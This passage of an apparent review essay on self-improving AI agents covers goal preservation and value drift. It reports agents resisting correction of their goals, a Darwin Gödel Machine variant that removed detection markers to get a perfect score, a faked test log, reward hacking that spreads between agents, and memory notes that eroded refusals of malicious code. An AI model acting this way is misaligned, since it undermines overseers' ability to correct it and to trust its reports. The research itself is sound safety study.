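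Both experiments mainly tested whether agents broke rules or took more than they needed, and neither varied how much work the agents had ahead of them. A coding agent that spent 20 minutes, with permission, on a debugging tool whenever it had a hundred bugs to fix would probably have seemed to be doing its job well.

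## Whether an agent keeps its goals when it changes itself

The models in these experiments could edit prompts and files but not their weights, where most of a language model's goals are. An agent that retrained itself would put its goals at much greater risk. Salib argues that such an agent couldn't be sure of keeping them, though Omohundro and Bostrom both think it would usually try.

Goal preservation means that an agent keeps, or tries to keep, its present final goals through changes to itself. The argument for it resembles the argument for self-improvement:

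1. An agent judges each available action by how well it expects the results to serve its present final goals.
2. A later version of the agent will usually do more for those goals if it still has them.
3. Therefore the agent will usually reject changes that would make it pursue other goals.

Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against what it used to want, so an agent that foresees this has a strong reason to prevent it. The argument requires this foresight, and *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes it only for an agent intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter its utility function. Even Gallow, who doubts much of the instrumental convergence thesis, finds that agents with random desires would tend to preserve those desires.

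The argument applies to bad goals as well as good ones. Omohundro's badly specified chess robot, whose goal is to raise the number in its register, has the same reason to protect that goal as a better-designed robot has to protect the goal of winning. The badly specified robot also has a reason to resist designers who try to correct the mistake, because after the correction it would no longer make the number as large as it could.

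### When an agent would change its goals on purpose

Both writers list exceptions. In each one the agent still judges the change by its present goals, but those goals favor the change.

The simplest case in which an agent would change its goals is when it has a goal about its own goals. Omohundro imagines a utility function that rewards an agent for every moment in which its stored utility function has the value zero, so the agent does best by overwriting the stored function. He considers this too obscure for anyone to build, but Bostrom gives a more natural example, an agent that wants to become one motivated by compassion. Similarly, a person may decide to have a child while expecting to come to value the child in a way they don't yet.

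An agent may also delete part of its utility function to save storage. Suppose one part of the delivery agent's utility function applies only in snow. Storing and processing that part uses resources equivalent to 0.1 parcels a day. It matters on one day in 1,000, when it makes a difference worth 20 parcels, so its expected benefit is only 0.02 parcels a day. The agent does better to delete it. This could be dangerous if the deleted part was a safety rule for rare emergencies. An agent that valued safety highly enough would keep the rule, but only if it didn't underestimate how often emergencies happen.

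Other exceptions arise because of how other agents respond to an agent's goals. Omohundro credits Shulman with the idea that an agent might deter attacks by giving itself a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then showing its new utility function to potential attackers. Bostrom adds that an agent could earn trust by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others verify that it has done so. Others may also prefer that an agent have certain goals. If people will switch off any AI that cares only about paperclips, such an AI may get more paperclips by coming to care about people as well. It might get even more by only pretending to care about them, so this exception depends on how well people can inspect its goals.

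Bostrom also mentions that an agent may have to restate a goal to preserve it when its picture of the world changes. For example, a robot told to keep a room full of heat might at first believe that heat is a fluid. Once it learns that there is no such fluid, it has to work out what its goal now refers to. A self-improving agent would probably face this problem often, and the old goal may not settle which restatement is right.

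### Three ways to judge a change

The basic argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens when it doesn't. At each step in the paper's model, the agent takes an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and also chooses either its next utility function or its next policy, the rule by which it selects actions. The agent can make any change at any time, and doing so takes no effort.

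To decide what to do, the agent has to estimate how good the rest of the future will be. The estimate depends on which utility function scores the future and which policy the agent expects to choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, and it expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes.
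- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but it expects any new policy it adopts to choose its later actions.

In symbols, let u be the present utility function and u′ the next one, and let π be the present policy and π′ the next one. Let h be the history after the agent's next action, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later utility less weight. V stands for the value of everything after that, with a subscript u if the present utility function scores it. The agents then maximize the expected values of

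hedonistic: u′(h) + γV(h, π)

ignorant: u(h) + γVᵤ(h, π)

realistic: u(h) + γVᵤ(h, π′).

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose there is no discounting, the agent has ten games left, each win is worth 1, and it expects to win eight if it tries. Once it has typed the command, it will have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it then wins none.

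| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent scores the ten games by the utility function it will have when it plays them, and that function gives every game a 1, whether the agent wins or loses. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can't rate any plan higher than giving itself the highest possible utility in all circumstances. Afterward, it may not care whether anyone switches it off. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility, and it might be hard to stop.

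The ignorant agent scores the games by wins, but it expects to go on playing as it does now even after typing the command. Typing it and not typing it therefore look equally good, and the agent may ruin itself by accident. It would be just as indifferent to a real improvement, because it would still expect to win eight games even if new code would let it win nine. So an agent with a reason to improve its own algorithms must already have some of the realistic agent's foresight. It may not have enough to protect its goals, because it could correctly predict that retraining will make it stronger at chess but fail to predict that retraining will also change those goals.

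The realistic agent sees that its later self would stop trying to win, and it still cares about winning. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if such an agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by the original utility function, in all the situations the agent actually reaches. A new policy that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value than the present one, so an agent that is choosing optimally won't adopt it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies to each one after it. The agent can still accept harmless changes, such as faster code that picks the same moves, and its designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification.

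Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent performs well almost by definition, because they measure performance by the same utility function that the agent maximizes. If the function is wrong, the agent will resist correction. Designers might also want an agent to learn gradually what people value, but a realistic agent would prefer to stop learning and keep the values it has so far. It may also stop exploring its environment, because it usually expects exploration to lower its utility. The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it, so a realistic chess agent that gets its results from a computer program might still alter the program to report wins.

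### The timing problem

A realistic agent keeps its goals because it judges possible futures by the goals it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality. They argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by giving up a goal, because by the time it has failed to take a required means to that goal, it no longer has the goal.

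The online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* includes the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. She did not fail at the goal on Monday, because nobody offered her cake, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. Southan says that she fails by "the goal" but never by "her goal."

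One critic replies with a similar case. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is failing to do something she knows is necessary to get one, not because the wall stays unpainted later.

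Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to give up the means to a goal, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. The critic's argument seems stronger, because on the first day Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she will still care about it tomorrow.

Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that AIs wouldn't be irrational to give up their goals, and he doesn't predict that they will. He also finds it plausible that developers will build AIs whose preferences protect themselves, for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality.

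How an agent scores its options matters more for predicting its behavior than whether we call it rational. If Ronya counts only failures at goals she has at the time, keeping her goal and giving it up both score zero, so she is indifferent. If she expects to miss some of the cake, giving up the goal looks better. If she also counts successes at goals she has at the time, then she, like the hedonistic agent, should adopt the easiest goal she can think of. Southan denies that his argument is about hedonistic agents, but it is hard to describe an agent that pursues a goal competently for years and is also indifferent to losing it. A developer who wants an AI to finish a long project has a practical reason to build one that scores the whole project by the AI's present goal.

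### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that they choose perfectly, which no real agent does. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak use the same model but first let the agent's choices fall short of the best available value by up to a small amount ε. As before, the agent discounts the future, so utility one step later counts for γ times as much.

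Discounting is what lets a small mistake become a large one. Suppose the agent makes a change to itself that will cost it an amount δ at step t. At step 1 this loss counts for only γ^(t−1)δ. As long as that figure is no more than ε, the agent may accept the change. The loss at step t can therefore be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1),

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could have achieved from then on.

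With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can achieve at most 10 units of discounted value. The possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and all 10 units by step 67. Judged from step 1, even that total loss counts as only 0.01, because the agent gives so little weight to step 67. This is a serious problem if the designers care about step 67 as much as step 1 and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

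Other kinds of error don't grow this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 of the 10 units, however late one checks. If its beliefs are off by up to 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.7. Such an agent won't choose a change that looks worse by its slightly mistaken standards, so the mistake stays the same size, which is reassuring only if it was small to begin with.

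These figures are worst-case limits, not forecasts. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. An agent whose mistakes are random, rather than as harmful as possible, might do much better. But real agents could also do worse, because nothing guarantees that every mistake will be smaller than some known ε.

Even rare errors add up over a long series of changes. If each change independently has a 99% chance of leaving the agent's goal intact, the chance that the goal survives 100 changes is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

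| Chance that one change leaves the goal intact | After 10 changes | After 100 changes | After 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that plans to change itself 1,000 times and wants a 90% chance of keeping its goal needs a method that fails no more than about once in 10,000 changes. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 trial changes with no failures, at the usual 95% confidence level.

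Values are more likely to drift gradually, although the table treats a goal as either intact or lost. If each change shifts an agent's values by a small amount in a random direction, many of the shifts cancel out, and after 100 changes the values have typically moved only about ten times as far as in one change. If the shifts all go in the same direction, because every round of training rewards the same shortcut, the values move 100 times as far as in one change. An agent that compares each new version only with the previous one may miss this drift, since each step can be too small to notice. Comparing each version with the original would catch more, if the agent still has a reliable record of what it originally wanted.

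### Whether an AI would repair its own values

The table's figures also apply only if a damaged goal stays damaged. Suppose again that each change has a 1% chance of damaging the goal, but that an agent with a damaged goal has a 20% chance of repairing it at each later change. The chance that the goal is intact would then level off at about 95%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think an AI wouldn't make such repairs. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the book's website, they argue that an AI will fix its flaws according to "its current conception of what counts as a 'flaw.'" An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't see that as a flaw.

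*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* distinguishes mistaken beliefs from unwanted goals. An AI that keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments has a reason to fix the problem, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall has no such reason to change its goal. When it examines the goal, it finds that keeping it leads to more giant cheesecakes. It may also understand that its designers meant something else. Similarly, people can understand that evolution shaped them to spread their genes and still prefer raising a few children to donating as much sperm or as many eggs as possible.

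Yudkowsky and Soares also expect reflection to damage values that start out partly good. For example, an AI might have something like human curiosity, realize that it could calculate the value of new information directly, and remove its curiosity because it is a crude substitute for that calculation. People usually keep their curiosity because they have come to value it for its own sake.

The opposing view is that roughly good values could correct themselves. People sometimes improve their values by thinking about them. Someone who cares only about their own group may come to see enslaving strangers as wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such changes happen, and that people often become kinder as they learn more, but see this as a fact about some human minds, not about intelligence.

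But the optimistic view can work within an AI's present preferences, provided they include one about its own values, as in Bostrom's example of the agent that wants to become compassionate. Suppose an AI's strongest goal is to do what its designers intended, but it has slightly misunderstood what that was. Its error is then a mistaken belief, like the overconfident predictions about biology, and the AI has the same kind of reason to correct it. The AI has no such reason if training has instead given it a final goal that merely resembles the intended one.

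The dispute is largely about what training puts into an AI before it starts to change itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's preferences about its own values will be no kinder than its other preferences. In Naam's experiment, language models added rules about honesty and protecting people, which is some evidence against this view for current models. But they were editing a document at a researcher's request, and the values they wrote down may not be the ones that would guide them if they retrained their own weights.

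If an agent sincerely wished to have the intended values, self-repair would slow the drift a great deal but not stop it, because a change could damage the wish itself. Suppose one in ten errors does this, so that each change has a 0.1% chance of removing the agent's reason to make repairs. The wish then has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 changes, but only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

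A different reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that an AI's values may not need to be exactly right. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith agrees that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would be a disaster if it became superintelligent and pursued them as hard as it could. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse chances to go rogue. He thinks such AIs can behave well enough even if their motives are quite strange, just as an image classifier can be reliable in ordinary use without judging every picture as a person would. He also thinks today's training makes human-like motives more likely than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, because models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down opportunities for power when they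 are smarter than people and have alien drives.

Carlsmith's approach would let people do some of the repairs. An AI that accepts correction doesn't have to notice its own flaws, because its developers can look for them and retrain it. This works only if the developers find the flaws and the AI still accepts correction after every change it makes to itself. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense would protect its willingness to accept correction only if it already valued that willingness.

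## How the pursuit of capability can override intended values

An agent can keep its values through every change it makes to itself and still act against its designers' intentions. Suppose developers want a coding agent to protect customers' data while it fixes bugs, but it copies the customer database to an unsecured server because its debugging tools run faster there. The agent may still care about protecting the data but care more about debugging faster. It may instead have stopped caring about the data after it retrained itself on its own successful bug fixes. Or it may never have cared, and left the database alone in earlier tests only because it had nothing to gain by copying it.

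A developer could tell these cases apart even though the agent behaves the same way in each. If faster debugging outweighed the agent's concern for the data, the agent should leave the database alone when copying it would save only a second. If retraining changed the agent's values, a version saved beforehand should refuse to copy the database in the same situation. If the agent never acquired that concern, both versions should copy the database even for a very small gain.

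The remedy depends on the cause. Giving data protection more weight helps if something else outweighs it, but the improvement won't last if the agent's next round of training reduces that weight again.

### When the gain outweighs the harm

Suppose an agent could take extra processors from a shared cluster. It would then complete 40 more tasks, but it would also interrupt someone else's work. Let w be the number of completed tasks the agent would give up to avoid that harm. It takes the processors if

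40 − w > 0,

or in other words if w is below 40. A weight of 1,000 therefore looks very safe.

Now suppose the agent improves its software, so that the same processors let it complete m times as many extra tasks. It takes the processors if 40m > w. With w = 1,000, m must exceed 25, which takes 18 rounds of self-improvement if each round raises output by 20%. Making w ten times as large delays the harm by only 13 rounds. Because the gain keeps multiplying, it eventually exceeds any fixed weight.

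| Situation | Agent takes the processors when | Rounds of 20% improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1,000 | m > 25 | 18 |
| w = 10,000 | m > 250 | 31 |
| w = 1,000, and asking first would allow 38 extra tasks | m > 500 | 35 |
| w = 1,000, and at most 500 extra tasks count | Never | None |
| A strict constraint forbids the harm | Never | None |

This argument assumes that the agent's goal is open-ended, that the harm doesn't grow along with the gain, and that the agent can't get the gain without the harm. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the agent could complete 38 extra tasks by asking for processors, taking them without asking would gain only 2m tasks. If it became persuasive enough to get all 40 by asking, it would have no reason to take them without asking. So capability can also help an agent avoid harm, and an agent with any concern about the harm has reason to use it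 for that. The workplace experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues is consistent with this, since agents took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the approved procedure couldn't succeed.

Designers could also cap the goal. If at most 500 extra tasks count, a weight of 1,000 is enough however capable the agent becomes. The agent may still work endlessly to make sure of its 500 tasks, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, but it will never accept more than 500 units of harm to do so. A cap protects less well against uncertain harms. If taking the processors has a 10% chance of interrupting someone's work, the expected harm is 100, and the agent accepts it for any gain above 100. To prevent this, the weight would have to be at least 5,000.

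Under a strict constraint, the agent discards every plan that does the harm, however much the plan would gain, and picks the best of the rest. But almost every plan carries some small risk of harm, and a constraint against any risk would leave the agent with almost nothing to do, so designers need a threshold. Suppose the agent may go ahead whenever the risk is below 1%. If it carries out 100 separate plans with a risk of 0.9% each, it has about a 60% chance of doing the harm at least once. A constraint can also be worded too narrowly. For example, a rule against interrupting people's work doesn't forbid the agent from building a successor without that rule, and such a successor would complete more tasks.

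Thorstad replies, as he does about the bank robbery, that an agent that cares about a harm counts it as a cost. But w already represents that cost, and the agent's choice depends on how large it is compared with the gain. Thorstad sees little reason to expect either rapid swamping or "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent gives human disempowerment far less negative value than it should.

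Thorstad says he wouldn't throw aside his own scruples "even for great instrumental gain", so they seem to act as a constraint rather than a fixed weight, or else his desire for money seems to level off. Some models may resemble him. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none of the shortcuts in the workplace experiment, even when they had no other way to finish the task. But the gains there were small, and nobody has offered a model a gain comparable to m = 500.

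### When a means becomes an end

Values can also go wrong earlier, while an agent is still learning what to pursue. Training reinforces whatever the agent did on the way to a reward, including steps that were only useful as preparation. The agent may then come to value those steps for their own sake.

Thorstad cites the usual example, a game-playing agent that Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored chests. Training could miss this problem because, in a level with three keys and ten chests, every key is useful, and an agent that rushes for every key opens as many chests as one that takes only what it needs. In a level with ten keys and three chests, collecting seven of the keys wastes time. Thorstad also mentions an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then caused deforestation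 elsewhere.

Capability could become an end in itself in the same way. If a coding agent does better on many kinds of training task when it starts by building tools, training rewards building tools, and the agent could come to value them for their own sake. It would then build a tool even when it had only one bug to fix, so the break-even formula for self-improvement would no longer predict its behavior.

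Thorstad expects fewer such misunderstandings in language models than in these simple agents, because language models learn from text on nearly every subject and their training covers many more situations. This argument is convincing for keys, since a wide range of levels would include some with too many keys, but it is less convincing for capability. Greater capability is useful in almost every situation a developer might add, so broad training does little to separate a desire for capability from a desire for the things it helps achieve.

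The evidence from language models is thin. In Stroganov's run, GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times to no apparent benefit, which looks a little like improvement for its own sake, but the model was also following its instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer case, a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past cases and how customers had rated it. After the agent received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, it began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings, and its previously stable rate of unsafe answers rose abruptly. Refunds may still have been only a means to high ratings. Telling the agent that refunds no longer affect its ratings would test this. If it kept giving them, it would have something like the key collector's problem.

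### What self-improvement does to refusals

The refund agent was part of a larger study by Shao and colleagues of "misevolution", their term for self-improvement that takes an unintended and harmful direction. They examined four ways an agent can improve: training its own model, storing memories, making or adopting tools, and rearranging its workflow (the series of steps in which it calls the model).

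Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model trained this way responded less safely to harmful requests afterward, although the problems it had invented contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the models every 10 steps for 200 steps, they found that safety declined gradually. Another self-trained agent, which operated a computer, avoided phishing websites before its training but clicked on them afterward.

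Memory also had a large effect. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarized its strategies. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. In the workflow test, an automatic search spent 20 rounds looking for the series of steps that solved the most coding problems. The resulting workflow, which seemed harmless, was to write three answers independently and then combine them into one. But the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was for malicious code.

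| Requests for malicious code | Before | After self-improvement | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with memory: request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with new workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with new workflow: request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The fixes were short instructions, for example to treat memories as references rather than rules. Shao and colleagues instead tried extra safety training on one of the self-trained models, which raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proposes keeping a small "safety circuit" fixed while the rest of a model changes.

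The results on tools are alarming but are weaker evidence about values. Eight models each made a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. On average, they handled 65.5% of these second tasks unsafely. When Shao and colleagues gave six models public software projects with hidden malicious code, the most cautious model rejected only 7.28% of them. It rejected 69.0% when told to check for safety. These tests didn't compare agents before and after self-improvement, and many of the failures look like carelessness or poor skill at spotting flaws.

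Only the self-training results involve a change in the model itself. In the memory and workflow tests, the weights stayed the same, and deleting the notes would bring back the agent that refused almost everything. The tendency to refuse was still there, but something in the prompt had more influence, so the value was closer to being outweighed than changed. The malicious code harms its victim just as much either way, but an agent whose values were only outweighed is much easier to repair.

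### Testing whether self-improvement was the cause

An agent with memory has a longer prompt, and models sometimes behave worse with long prompts whatever they contain. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. Every model carried out more harmful requests with the notes than without them on all three benchmarks. To check whether prompt length was the cause, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser.

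| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length made little difference, so the content of the notes must have been responsible. Zhao and colleagues argue that notes on successful tasks show an agent how to proceed but never when to stop. Giving GPT-4o more notes at a time made it even less safe. Notes about refusing harmful tasks helped, but they also led agents to refuse harmless ones.

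They also read through the cases where a model went from a safe response to an unsafe one. In a test with household tasks, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the notes helped the model produce its answer in the right format. Without the notes, the model had been failing at the harmful task rather than declining it, so some of the safety that these agents appeared to lose had only been incompetence.

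Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEABench* that Shao and colleagues compared overall rates without tracing individual failures to particular changes. *SEABench* pairs each self-improving agent with a twin that can't change itself. Both act as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The self-improving agent may revise its instructions, memory or tools as it works. Das and colleagues then freeze it and give both agents tasks that they could complete safely. In one case, a self-improving agent turned feedback on an earlier task into a general rule and later disclosed access information that the recipient didn't need, while its twin didn't disclose it.

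Across three models and three kinds of change, the self-improving agents completed more tasks than their unchanging twins in all but one comparison. In every comparison, they also had safety failures that an AI judge attributed to their own earlier changes, while the twins stayed safe. The method partly guaranteed that the twins would stay safe, because Das and colleagues began with safety tests that the unchanging agent had passed, then revised the tasks up to five times each to find ones that only the self-improving agent would fail. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that such failures occur, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in ordinary use.

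### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In these studies, agents improved at ordinary tasks and became less safe as a side effect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent designed to improve its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. In practice, most changes cannot be proven beneficial, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

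The system starts with one agent, which consists of a language model whose weights never change and a small program with two tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores and fewer working offspring are more likely to be picked as parents.

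After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In a control experiment, the original agent wrote all the changes and progress soon slowed, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. The changes also helped a different model. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

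Researchers testing the Darwin Gödel Machine found no harmful behavior in its coding runs, but a smaller experiment went wrong. When a conversation grew long, the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes how the model faked a log of passing tests that it had never run. The agent later read the log and concluded that its changes worked.

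Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from imitating tool calls instead of making them. Their program inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, then searched the model's ordinary text for copies of the markers, which would indicate imitation. The highest possible score was 2. One variant, from a line of agents that tried remedies such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the output, reached 1.67 by honest means. Another reached 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, although the instructions said not to change them. The detector then found nothing, even though the agent had not solved the problem.

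The model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. A comment in its new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which a programmer might write while tidying up. But the model's intent didn't affect the outcome. The designers wanted honest tool use, but the system measured a score, and the variant with the perfect score would have had an advantage as a parent for later versions. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they found that this kind of change was more common when the code was visible. They caught this one because the archive records every change.

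These results show that a self-improvement process can favor something its designers didn't want, even when no agent has a drive toward it. They aren't evidence that an agent would seek capability unasked, because all of the self-improvement was assigned.

### Selection among variants

The same process could spread a disregard for safety. Suppose 1% of an agent's variants ignore some safety limit and score 10% higher as a result, and that variants leave descendants in proportion to their scores. The ratio of careless to careful variants then grows by 10% in each generation. The careless ones make up about 54% of the total after 50 generations and more than 99% after 100. This happens without any agent changing its values, because the careful variants leave fewer descendants.

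For this to happen, variants must differ in how well they respect the limit, their descendants must inherit the difference, and respecting the limit must lower the score. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the last condition is common because safety training makes models worse at reasoning. It also warns that every generation can pass its safety check while the series drifts beyond what is acceptable, much as small errors compound in a single agent.

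Checks can still work if they catch enough careless variants. In the example, removing just over 9% of them in each generation would cancel their advantage. Designers can also include safety in the score, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, so that selection favors it. But when they tried this for one kind of honesty in their marker experiment, the highest-scoring variant had disabled the measurement.

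*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports an experiment on how often a higher score means a real improvement. Agents repeatedly tried to improve code using tests they could see, while the researchers also ran tests the agents couldn't see. The visible score rose without any gain on the hidden tests in 73.8% of the attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors and 46.8% of the attempts at a set of algorithm problems. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these cases may involve code that fits the visible tests too closely rather than deliberate cheating, but selection by the visible score would reward both. Asking the agents to criticize their own work reduced the problem by 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the graphics cases but made no consistent difference on the algorithm problems.

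Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, includes the same effect in a mathematical theory, in which a system's internal score agrees less and less with an outside score as the system optimizes the internal one. Chojecki advises strengthening whatever checks the work before strengthening whatever produces it. Newer systems have mostly refined the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that guides its choices by a measure of how productive a whole lineage is. That should make it better at finding agents that improve over many generations, but it would help preserve safety only if the measure included safety.

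### Cheating that spreads between agents

A way of working can also spread without being passed to descendants, because agents that work together can copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it.

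Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's code, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

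Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which fits the finding that they copied the same cheat less often when they read in the record that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Vaid's other explanation is that agents see in the record a method that passes the test, which would explain why many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

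Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the ranking may depend on the setting. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These experiments only partly support the claim that variants that put capability first will spread. The cheats earned a passing grade but didn't make any agent more capable. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. The models' weights were fixed, and the rule was in every agent's instructions throughout, so the agents' values probably didn't change. Seeing an accepted cheat seems to have influenced them more than the rule did. The experiments do show cheating spreading much faster than carelessness did in the selection example, where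 a careless variant needed 50 generations to become a majority. Here, a single accepted cheat was enough to get most of a team to cheat in one round.

The habit of cheating didn't last well. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted a cheater in networks of 256 agents, where cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The effect might last longer if developers trained a new model on work that an automatic check had accepted, because the cheats could then shape its weights, but Vaid leaves that question open.

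## Proposals for systems that improve themselves and keep their values

Nobody designed the agents in these experiments to protect their values while they improved. Several researchers have proposed systems that would, but they differ on whether such a system should accept, endorse or pursue improvement. Suppose developers plan to retrain a coding agent so that it finds bugs faster. An agent that accepts improvement doesn't interfere. An agent that endorses improvement has judged, by its own values, that the retraining is a good idea. An agent that pursues improvement looks for ways to retrain itself without being asked.

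An agent can pursue improvement without accepting correction. Omohundro's badly specified chess robot, for example, tries to improve itself but wouldn't accept a correction to its goal. An obedient agent, on the other hand, might accept retraining that it considers a mistake. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, treat acceptance as a kind of trust, where one agent trusts another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance. An AI that trusted its developers in this sense would neither encourage nor prevent their changes to it.

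An AI that accepts improvement without pursuing it depends least on its own values, because people can still find and correct mistakes. An AI that pursues improvement may change faster than anyone can check, so its values have to stay intact without human correction.

### Omohundro's case for shaping the drive

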